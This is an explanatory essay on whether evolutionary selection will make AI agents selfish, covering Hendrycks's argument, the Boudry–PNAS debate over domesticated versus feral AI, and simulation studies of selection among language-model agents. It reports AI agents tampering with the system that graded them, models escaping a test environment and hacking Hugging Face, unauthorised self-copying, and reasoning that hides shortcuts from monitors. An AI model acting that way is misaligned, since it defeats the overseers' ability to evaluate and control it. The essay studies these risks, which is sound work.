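Natural selection has also produced a good deal of altruism. Vampire bats feed members of their group that found no blood that night, and sterile ants work all their lives for their colony. Hendrycks considers the main mechanisms proposed to explain such behaviour and argues that none of them would reliably protect people from AI agents.

**Reciprocity.** Animals may help others who will repay them, or because helping earns them a good reputation. Hendrycks accepts that AIs might cooperate with people for this reason while people have something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable, he expects them to have as little reason to cooperate with people as people have to cooperate with ravens. They might still reciprocate with each other.

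Lo and Zhao built a model that supports both parts of this claim. Helping people reduces an AI lineage's growth, but after a shared failure people may prefer to restore the lineages that helped them. Suppose an unhelpful lineage grows 5% per generation, a helpful one doesn't grow, and both fail once every 20 generations. If people restore half of the helpful lineage but only a tenth of the unhelpful one, then after 20 generations the helpful lineage is at 50% of its original size and the unhelpful one is at about 25%. If the unhelpful lineage can instead restore half of itself, it reaches about 126%.

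Helping people can benefit an AI even when it slows the AI's growth, but the benefit shrinks as AIs learn to recover by themselves. It also depends on people knowing which AIs have helped them. If an AI makes people richer and they buy more computing power for every AI, its rivals share the benefit without slowing their own growth by helping.

People may also stop checking AIs and rewarding the helpful ones. Lo and Zhao point out that the burden falls on those who do this, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results. Even when selection favours some help from AIs, that help may not be enough for humans to survive.

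Trade is a related reason to cooperate. In his slides, Hendrycks argues that as AIs become more advanced, they will gain less from trading with people. Economists would answer that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. That is true as long as the gains exceed the trouble of dealing with people, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

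A gene for helping relatives can spread if relatedness is greater than the helper's cost divided by the recipient's benefit. This is Hamilton's rule, which Hendrycks accidentally prints with the inequality reversed. The error doesn't affect his argument, which is that AIs would favour each other because people are not their kin. He adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

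Relatedness matters because a relative is more likely than average to carry the same disposition to help, not because of overall resemblance. People don't carry an AI's dispositions, but they can reward helpful AIs. Lo and Zhao find that accurate rewards can play the same role as relatedness in a condition like Hamilton's rule.

**Group selection.** Groups whose members help each other may do better than groups whose members don't. Hendrycks replies that groups of only AIs would eventually outperform mixed groups, since people would add little. He also warns that competition between groups encourages hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are kind to their own troop and vicious to others. If he is right, people would be the outsiders, but the AIs might still care sincerely about one another.

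**Morality and reason.** More intelligent AIs might also be more moral. Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them will act on them. He doesn't deny any of these, but he thinks it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all three.

His example is a utilitarian AI, which aims to maximize happiness. It might decide that humans take up too much space and energy and replace them with happier digital minds. This would be selfish by Hendrycks's definition, since AIs would spread by displacing humans. But the AI's terminal goal would be the happiness of all, which is highly unselfish.

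### Fitness as a terminal goal

Hendrycks makes one direct claim about terminal goals, which he calls "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own code, they can edit their values, and some may come to value fitness for its own sake. AIs that value anything else more would probably lose out to them. Eventually, beauty, pleasure and love would disappear from the values of competitive AIs, leaving "fitness maximizers" that care only about spreading.

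Fitness convergence is a much stronger claim than the prediction of selfish behaviour. An AI that loves beauty can keep up with its competitors if, like the patient sand-counter, it puts off making music until it is secure. Anyone arguing for fitness convergence therefore has to explain why this patience would fail, for example because the competition never ends.

An AI that loves beauty also has a reason not to edit that love away, because its future self would then stop caring about music. Some AIs might change their values by mistake, or because rivals who can read their code demand it, and those AIs might then spread. But the ability to edit values also makes them easier to keep. Hendrycks's claim also differs from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that agents with many different goals will want resources and survival as means to those goals.

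### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that the argument is entirely verbal. Economics and evolutionary biology are full of formal models, and he could not see why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one. He also thought the paper relied on odd anecdotes, such as one about a dog in Paris that supposedly pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks by rescuing them.

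Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. He also wanted the model to let people use the kinds of contract that employers use when they can't watch an employee all the time.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. If an employee doesn't mind risk, the employer can charge them a fixed fee and let them keep all the profit, which gives them a strong incentive to work hard. An employee who dislikes risk would want a safer contract and would work less, but often still a fair amount. Cowen suggests that AIs might respond in the same way, and that people would stop investing in AIs that did no work. Such contracts could work on agents with many different terminal goals, as long as the payment was useful to them.

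Researchers have since built models with some of these features. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users decide whether to adopt an AI and how often to check it, while developers decide whether to make it safe. If everyone adopts AI without checking it, developers make it safe only when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety.

In one set of simulations, making AI safe reduced developers' payoffs by 0.5, while the penalty for unsafe AI was only 0.1. When checking an AI reduced users' payoffs only slightly, developers still came to make safe AI, because users stopped adopting AIs that had let them down. When checking reduced users' payoffs by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it reduced them by 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Users' preferences can therefore favour safe AI, as Cowen hoped, but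 only if users can tell whether an AI is safe.

That is also the main difficulty with selecting AIs that please people. Harris shows that if an AI can gain fitness both by being capable and by deceiving the people who judge it, selection favours both. He suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement, but tests can fail too. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, much of the activity of about 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

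So Cowen was right that the model should include people's choices, and the effect of those choices depends on how well people can judge AIs. None of these models yields a chance of disaster close to 80%. They give conditions under which helpful behaviour spreads or disappears, and how often those conditions will hold is an empirical question.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and expects each to have flaws. Developers could give an AI an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and could inspect its internal workings for signs of deception. They could also have it consult a simulated "moral parliament". If people thought utilitarianism had a 40% chance of being right, utilitarians would get 40% of the seats and would have to bargain with the rest.

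He also wants governments to regulate AI and to cooperate internationally to reduce competitive pressure. For the next several decades, he would avoid giving AIs rights, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. For the same reason, he would avoid building AIs that can suffer or that deserve rights.

Hendrycks's most unusual proposal is an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that would work together, with human help, to stop any one AI from seizing power. In the law-breaking model, such a group could raise an AI's chance of getting caught and the penalty it would face. Hendrycks acknowledges that the group would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the group turned against people.

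## Selection by people and selection by survival alone

Hendrycks's prediction depends on AI systems facing the kind of selection that made many wild animals selfish. Dogs, sheep and wheat evolved too, but people decided which of them would breed. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI development so far resembles dog breeding much more than evolution in the wild.

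They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if people have lost that control. The boundary isn't sharp. Most house cats, for instance, roam unsupervised and choose their own mates, so many biologists consider them only partly domesticated.

### Darwinian spaces

The Lewontin conditions set a minimum, and populations meet them in very different ways. Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) describes a "Darwinian space", with a dimension for each important way evolving populations differ. Wild animals are a paradigm case. They vary in many small, random ways, and offspring closely resemble their parents. A small change in a trait usually makes only a small difference to fitness, and an individual's success depends more on its own traits than on luck. Other cases are marginal. Most computer viruses spread at different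 rates but don't mutate. Empires grow and shrink, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

AI development differs from biological evolution in its source of variation. Harris notes that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI may have little in common with its direct successor. Engineers also have some idea which changes will work before they try them, as aircraft designers did when they combined trial and error with some knowledge of aerodynamics.

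Copying fidelity affects what selection can preserve. Harris illustrates this with a model in which fitness is the height of a landscape and mutation scatters offspring around their parents. Suppose that two traits vary and the landscape has two hills. One has a peak fitness of 4 but is only as wide as a typical mutation, while the other has a peak fitness of 2 and is ten times as wide. By Harris's formula, a population on the tall hill multiplies by about 1.5 per generation and one on the low hill by about 1.8, so the less fit but more robust type wins. The population on the tall hill grows more slowly because mutation keeps moving the offspring of its fittest members off the hill.

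Computers copy a finished AI model almost perfectly, so copying gives selection no new differences to act on. But developers can change nearly everything about a model at once when they redesign it.

Animals inherit almost all their genes from their parents, but AI developers borrow freely from rivals and from older systems, especially when companies publish their models. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way. But borrowing can also speed up adaptation. Bacteria exchange genes, so a useful mutation doesn't have to occur separately in each line. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in an article that Stuff reprinted, describes how a language model might similarly work out what it needs to survive and replicate, and then find code that does it. When borrowing is common, a single technique may spread instead of a whole AI system, because a developer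 can copy a rival's useful technique without copying its other traits.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. People use it when they decide which variants to make and when they decide which to keep. The second decision matters more, because a breeder who waits for random mutations still chooses which animals breed.

Foresight makes evolution less Darwinian and can also make it faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of population after a change in the environment. If individuals can't change their inherited behaviour, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when few start with the right behaviour. If they learn and pass on what they have learned, it no longer matters how few started with it. If they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, they adapt faster still, as long as learning is effective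 enough.

### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses the Lewontin conditions to show that natural selection applies to AI, but breeding by people also meets those conditions. He then relies on examples from the wild, where selection was blind, to show that natural selection tends to produce selfishness.

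Dogs meet the Lewontin conditions as fully as wolves do. Showing that AIs meet the conditions therefore shows that they undergo natural selection only if the term includes breeding, which often produces animals that are far from selfish. Hendrycks's argument depends on this broad sense when it concludes that AIs undergo natural selection, but on a narrower sense that excludes breeding when it concludes that natural selection tends to make them selfish.

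People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so selection against aggression can be severe. Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to say that a cocker spaniel's genes are selfish in Dawkins's sense and use floppy ears to trick people into copying them. They argue that people's liking for floppy ears already explains why the ears spread.

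But breeders can want aggression too. Some bred pit bulls and rottweilers to fight, and such dogs sometimes injure their owners. An army might similarly develop AI systems to be as lethal as possible. These systems would still be domesticated, because people would control which ones the army copied. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that domesticated AI systems can be dangerous.

The objection shows that meeting the Lewontin conditions need not produce selfishness, but it doesn't show that AIs will be docile. That depends on what their breeders want and whether the breeders can get it.

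### Markets as breeders

Hendrycks answers that firms can't choose freely, since a firm that insists on docile AIs may lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between firms meets the Lewontin conditions and can have unintended results. They deny that it must favour dangerous products, because customers, regulators and courts also influence which products survive.

One of their examples is aviation, where airlines compete partly on safety because passengers want to arrive alive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Another is nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy and counting all accidents, even though some early critics expected competing suppliers to neglect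 safety.

These cases show that competition does not always erode safety, although both industries also had strict regulators. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers know how reactors fail, for example through a loss of coolant, and can check for each kind of failure. A general-purpose AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, and even its designers understand little of what happens inside it.

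They reply that wider use will lead to a wider range of tests, and that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong; some new varieties of potato, for example, turned out to be poisonous. But a poisonous potato soon makes somebody ill, and a plane crash is obvious, whereas customers can punish a company for a fault in its AI only if someone discovers it.

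### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

An intelligent AI might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI would do this, but they think it is a nearly circular explanation of how AIs become selfish, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For natural selection to be responsible, AIs would also have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

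The charge is fair against anyone who starts with docile AIs and uses deception to explain where selfish ones come from. But Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish if its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals. The sand-counter isn't selfish by that definition, because it values existing only as a means of counting sand, yet it has a reason to deceive anyone who might replace it. Deception for a purpose requires a goal that conflicts with what the breeders want, and many unselfish goals conflict with it. Boudry and Friederich associate this kind of argument with Bostrom and Omohundro and leave it outside the scope of their paper.

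Deception can also arise without intention, as when a moth's wing markings fool birds. If AIs that happen to mislead their evaluators receive more computing power, misleading behaviour will spread, as it does in Harris's model, even if none of the AIs wants anything. This requires only that the evaluators make mistakes that favour some AIs over others.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment and people gradually lose control. This distinction closely matches the one between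 domesticated and feral AI.

They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, because even very simple digital ones have done so. Parasites evolved in one called Tierra, where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing among them.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current methods are moving towards ecosystems. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests whether the new version can do anything interesting. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the tests are sets of coding problems chosen by people, so people still determine which agents have successors. He is right, although someone who fixes a test in advance has less control than a breeder who inspects every litter.

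A deeper disagreement is about which traits people select. Farmers bred animals for their milk or fur, which don't help an animal escape, but developers select AIs for intelligence, which might help an AI do so. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeding made animals easier to control, but selecting for intelligence will make AIs better at deceiving people and escaping.

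Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program gets better only at chess, whereas an agent that can write software and persuade people has abilities that would help it escape. His stronger argument is that ability alone doesn't give an AI a reason to escape. People bred dogs for obedience as well as for traits unrelated to control, and developers can select AIs for obedience too. Whether this works depends on developers still being able to recognise obedience in AIs cleverer than themselves.

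Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that the comparison with domestication assumes too much central control. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it. Even if the company selected for docility, online platforms may select for versions that hold people's attention or evade filters, and adversaries may select for versions that attack well. Boudry replies that dogs never had a central breeding programme either, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are unlikely to converge on one dangerous type.

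But they don't need to converge. The more breeders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will produce an AI that can escape, and one may be enough to start a feral population.

Boudry compares AIs that hold people's attention too well with cigarettes, which tobacco companies made as addictive as they could. He attributes the harm to the companies' pursuit of profit, not to blind evolution. This distinction is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but it doesn't change the harm to smokers.

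### The exchange in July 2026

Quillette published a version of Boudry's essay as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in May 2026, and PNAS ran a shorter version as a commentary in July. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought the three authors had overstated how close it was.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, pointed out that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions and had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also appealed to the precautionary principle, arguing that if the worst outcome is the collapse of society, regulators should not wait until they are certain of the danger.

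Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precaution can also do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of a risk of blood clots, although Covid-19 caused far more clots. He accepted that catastrophic and irreversible risks might be a special case, but doubted that expertise in machine learning was enough to judge what an AI would want.

He also denied that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's markings spread because they helped its ancestors survive, but he thinks that whether a deployed model fools someone has no effect on its future copies. In his view, a model that seems to scheme is continuing the kind of story that appears in its training data.

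This fits badly with another of his arguments. In his earlier essay, Boudry says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases, which he regards as domestication working as intended. If so, getting caught affects what a model's successors are like, and this selection favours deception that goes unnoticed.

Boudry also writes that language models do nothing unless someone asks them something. A reader replied by citing an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an agent can go far beyond its instructions without having evolved to do so, since nothing was inherited over generations.

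Regulators would need a practical way to tell breeding from an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" with measurable thresholds. Assessors would examine both the model and the whole system in which it operates.

### What breeders can see

Boudry and Friederich quote a passage from *On the Origin of Species* in which Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters," while nature can act on every internal organ. Müller and colleagues see a similar limit in AI, where people will have to judge complex systems by what they do instead of how they work, and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

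Suppose a model fails disastrously on one task in 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If a million people then give it one task each per day, it will fail about ten times a day.

Boudry replies that breeders have always worked like this, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But an aggressive dog can't plan to behave well until it has had puppies, whereas an AI that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

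Training could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might stop taking shortcuts, or it might keep taking them and stop mentioning them, and someone who read only the reasoning could not tell which. This example involves training one model rather than selecting from a population, but a breeder who chose among models by reading their reasoning could make the same mistake.

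Repeated testing can make such mistakes accumulate. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models beliefs that each have a test score and a true value, which may differ. Selection on the score can spread a deceptive belief until every model in the population has it.

Selection can also change a trait that nobody is trying to change. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had language-model agents do arithmetic in a market that charged them for the length of their output but did not fine them for wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because selection favored agents that wrote less, and those agents made more mistakes.

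Searching harder for improvements doesn't help if the standard is wrong. In Lo and Zhao's model, agents with a faulty measure of success reach the wrong behaviour sooner if they try more variants, even as their scores improve. Natural selection can eventually correct the error, because survival depends on what actually works.

For example, suppose one action succeeds in 80% of generations and another in the remaining 20%, and individuals who choose the wrong one leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members choose the first action. If they all chose it, the lineage would die out the first time it failed. If a faulty measure leads most lineages to settle on 60%, they grow about 9% less per generation than they would at 80%. A lineage that happened to settle on 80% would take about 50 generations, on average, to grow from 1% of the population to half.

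An AI can therefore fool a human evaluator more easily than it can fake survival. But natural selection corrects only mistakes that reduce survival or reproduction, so it doesn't correct behaviour that harms people if that behaviour helps an AI spread.

### AI that reproduces outside human control

Both sides of the PNAS debate accept that AI reproducing outside human control would be dangerous. If AIs copied themselves with heritable differences and competed for computing power, those best at avoiding deletion would tend to leave the most copies. Both sides also think people would struggle to get rid of them, because any imperfect attempt would spare the AIs best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, although he thinks some AIs will probably end up reproducing outside human control eventually, by accident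 or because someone releases them on purpose.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry about how soon this could become a serious threat. In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AIs from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that stricter regulation could have limited the known routes by which animal viruses reach people.

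Feral AIs would begin with traits that people had selected. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. It is unclear how long such traits would last. Boudry suggests in one essay that blind selection would take thousands of generations to produce selfish drives, and in another that it would take millions, but he derives neither figure. A variant that already exists can spread much faster, as the law-breaking agents did in the earlier calculation. A complicated new drive would probably take longer to evolve, but an agent that can plan doesn't need an evolved drive to see that deletion would stop it from reaching its goal.

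The two sides also disagree about how bad the result would be. Boudry expects something like the contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a global catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas a feral AI would need people only as long as they supplied its computers and electricity. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research treats such AIs as competitors that would eventually divert resources people need to survive.

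Competitors sometimes drive each other extinct, and Boudry mentions the large animals that humans wiped out during the last ice age. He argues that feral AIs, unlike those early humans, would face intelligent opponents, because people would have domesticated AIs on their side. His reassurance therefore depends on people keeping those AIs domesticated.

AIs that escaped human control might not undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that sufficiently intelligent AIs could plan their own evolution and choose their successors. An AI that loved music could then design successors that loved music. The goals of later AIs would depend partly on the goals the first ones had when they escaped, and partly on whether competition allowed them to keep those goals.

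## Simulated selection among AI agents

Researchers have begun to put AI agents under selection in simulations. Like breeders, the researchers choose the measure of fitness. Many of the agents are language models that companies had already trained, so their behaviour may come from selection, from that earlier training or from both.

### Language models in evolving populations

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The match has a fixed probability of ending after each round, and the language models are told this probability.

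Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each of twelve types. Ten types followed simple programs such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The other two were language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, instructed to maximise their total score. Every agent played every other agent, and a type's fitness was its average score per move. Copies of types that scored above average could then replace agents of the other types before the next of the five phases. Copying left the program or language model unchanged.

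The chance that a match ends after each round determines whether defecting scores higher than cooperating. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3 points per round, and a player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. If the chance is 25%, the match lasts four rounds on average, so cooperating earns 12 points and defecting earns 8. If the chance is 75%, the match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so cooperating earns 4 points and defecting earns 5.33.

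The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Chance of ending | Gemini's cooperation rate | GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | Gemini agents, first to last phase | GPT-4o mini agents, first to last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |

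With a 75% chance of ending, the only other survivors were eight agents playing a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and rounding the number of agents of each type hides small differences in fitness. A type with two agents will usually keep two unless its fitness is at least 12% above the average or 13% below it. No type's numbers changed in the 25% tournament with these models. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between strategies, but the rounding may partly explain the lack of change.

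Selection didn't always favour the less forgiving model. Gemini and GPT-4o mini also played Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku in a tournament where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. After an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four agents, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

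Selection sometimes changed the number of copies of each model, but it never changed the models themselves. Gemini's weights, the numbers set during training, were the same in the last phase as in the first, and it kept no memory of earlier matches. Its tendency to defect when few rounds were likely to remain came from its training and the information in its prompt. One of the 16 surviving Geminis would presumably go back to cooperating about 85% of the time if moved to the 10% tournament.

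The results also do not show that Gemini and GPT-4o mini had different goals. Both were instructed to maximise their score, and GPT-4o mini may have been trying to do so but reasoning badly. In one match with a 75% chance of ending, it noted the high chance but cooperated to build trust. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' written reasons influence their moves. They cite a rare case in which Gemini cooperated in the 75% tournament after wrongly calculating that the match would last four rounds. This is some evidence that Gemini was planning, but agents with different goals can plan in the same way.

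Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, applied selection to people's choice of assistant. Each of 512 simulated users had a "collective" or "selfish" attitude and one of three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. The models had already written strategies for each attitude, in response to prompts that asked for, say, an "altruistic" or "opportunistic" strategy, and had turned them into short computer programs, 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game.

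The agents played three games, each with 20 rounds. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally. A player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 from that contribution in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the shared-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the shared-resource game, players harvest a resource, such as a forest, that recovers only if enough of them limit their harvest.

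A user's fitness was the total payoff from four games, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each user was then paired with another at random and might copy that user's model and attitude, but drew a new program from the same pool instead of copying the other user's. Selection was weak. Users copied someone whose fitness was 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time, and someone with equal fitness 50% of the time, but small advantages add up over 2,000 generations. Random changes of model or attitude also kept some variety in the population.

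| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude at the end | Welfare at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Shared risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%). The 23% in the shared-risk game is about what a group of 64 would get if nobody ever contributed.

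Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them consist, by chance, entirely of users with a collective attitude. Those groups can earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of such users by chance.

The users inherited a word in a prompt, which the models interpreted in their own ways, so these results do not necessarily show selection for selfish AI. Willis and colleagues also ran the shared-resource game with selection four times as strong. In groups of four, the share of users with a collective attitude fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose slightly, from 91% to 94%. By then 87% of users had a "selfish" Gemini, whose programs happened to manage the resource well in small groups.

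The agents in these games could not talk to each other or punish individual cheats, and the users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast.

### Scores that hide differences

Selection can also leave a hidden trait free to vary. Eicher's simulation contains no language models. It represents each AI as a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. New AIs inherit their parents' beliefs, and fitness depends only on test scores.

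In the simplest version, scores and values follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. A belief counts as deceptive if its score is positive and its value is negative. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This gives 25% when score and value are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8 and 0% when ρ is 1. After selection with ρ = 0, the average share was 35%. Selection had removed many low-scoring beliefs, and about half of the high-scoring beliefs that replaced them had negative value.

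Average test scores ended at about 0.4 whatever the correlation was, so they did not reflect the differences in average true value, which ranged from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average score, 0.7, so they looked the same on the test, but their average values were 0.7 and −0.7 respectively. When 10% of all beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 10% counts only the deceptive cluster, while the 32% also includes beliefs from the other clusters that happened to have a positive score and a negative value.

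With strong selection, letting new AIs pick up beliefs that their parents lacked raised average scores from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value stayed slightly below zero.

Eicher also tried some remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.06 when used alone. Making scores track value more closely over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Combining both remedies, with new beliefs still entering the population, reduced the share by about 9 points and raised true value by 0.12 without lowering scores. These results are encouraging, but the simulation assumes that evaluators get better and doesn't explain how they could.

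"Value" in this model means benefit to the world. A deceptive belief might be an honest mistake that the test happens to reward, so the simulation doesn't model what AIs want. But a terminal goal that didn't affect test scores could vary in the same way.

### When two objectives conflict

An AI agent may have to choose between completing a task and following a rule, for example, when someone urgently requests a document that the agent perhaps should not share. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out which way of choosing makes a population of copies of one agent (a lineage) grow fastest.

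Suppose a share f of the copies does the task and the rest follow the rule. In each generation the environment rewards only one of these actions, and it is the same one for every copy. It rewards the task with probability p. Copies that took the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the others leave none. The lineage therefore grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards the rule. If the environment rewards the task in k out of T generations, the lineage's size is multiplied by

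mᵀ fᵏ (1 − f)ᵀ⁻ᵏ

To find the long-run growth rate, take the logarithm and divide by T. Over many generations k/T approaches p, so the rate approaches

g(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this is its highest point. The fastest-growing lineage therefore takes each action as often as the environment rewards it.

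The earlier example, in which one action succeeds in 80% of generations, is one such case. The table shows its growth rates, assuming that action is the task and each successful copy leaves two copies.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out |

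A copy is most likely to succeed if it always does the task, but a lineage dies out if all its copies do this.

Exact matching depends on strict assumptions. If each copy faced its own conditions, as it might with separate customers, some copies would succeed in every generation, and the lineage would grow fastest if all of them did the task. If all copies face the same conditions only half the time, the best share of copies doing the task is 88%. The best share is about 89% if all copies always face the same conditions but a copy that wrongly does the task still leaves a tenth of the usual number of copies.

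In a test environment that rewards only the task, p is 1, and selection favours agents that always do the task. Brennan and colleagues point out that this is true whatever objectives the agents started with, because selection acts only on what they do. Their model assumes the objectives stay fixed.

The result also leaves open how a lineage achieves the best split. All its copies might want both to finish the task and to follow the rule, and choose the task 80% of the time. Or 80% of the copies might want only to finish the task, and the other 20% only to follow the rule. Both lineages would grow at the same rate.

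### Selection, learning and flexible behaviour

Even when a population's behaviour changes in the direction that selection favours, selection may not be the cause. Imagine an agent that at first has no idea how often the environment rewards the task. After n generations, k of which rewarded the task, it does the task with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

If the environment has rewarded the task eight times out of ten, this probability is 75%. Now imagine many lineages that never learn, each with its own fixed probability of doing the task. At first, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Selection enlarges the lineages that fit the environment. Brennan and colleagues prove that the population's average behaviour follows the same formula, so after the same ten generations it is also 75%.

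Learning and selection can produce the same average behaviour in a population, but learning changes how each lineage behaves, while selection changes only the size of each lineage. Payne and Alloui-Cros counted the copies of each model in their tournaments, and the models themselves never changed, which makes the two explanations easy to distinguish.

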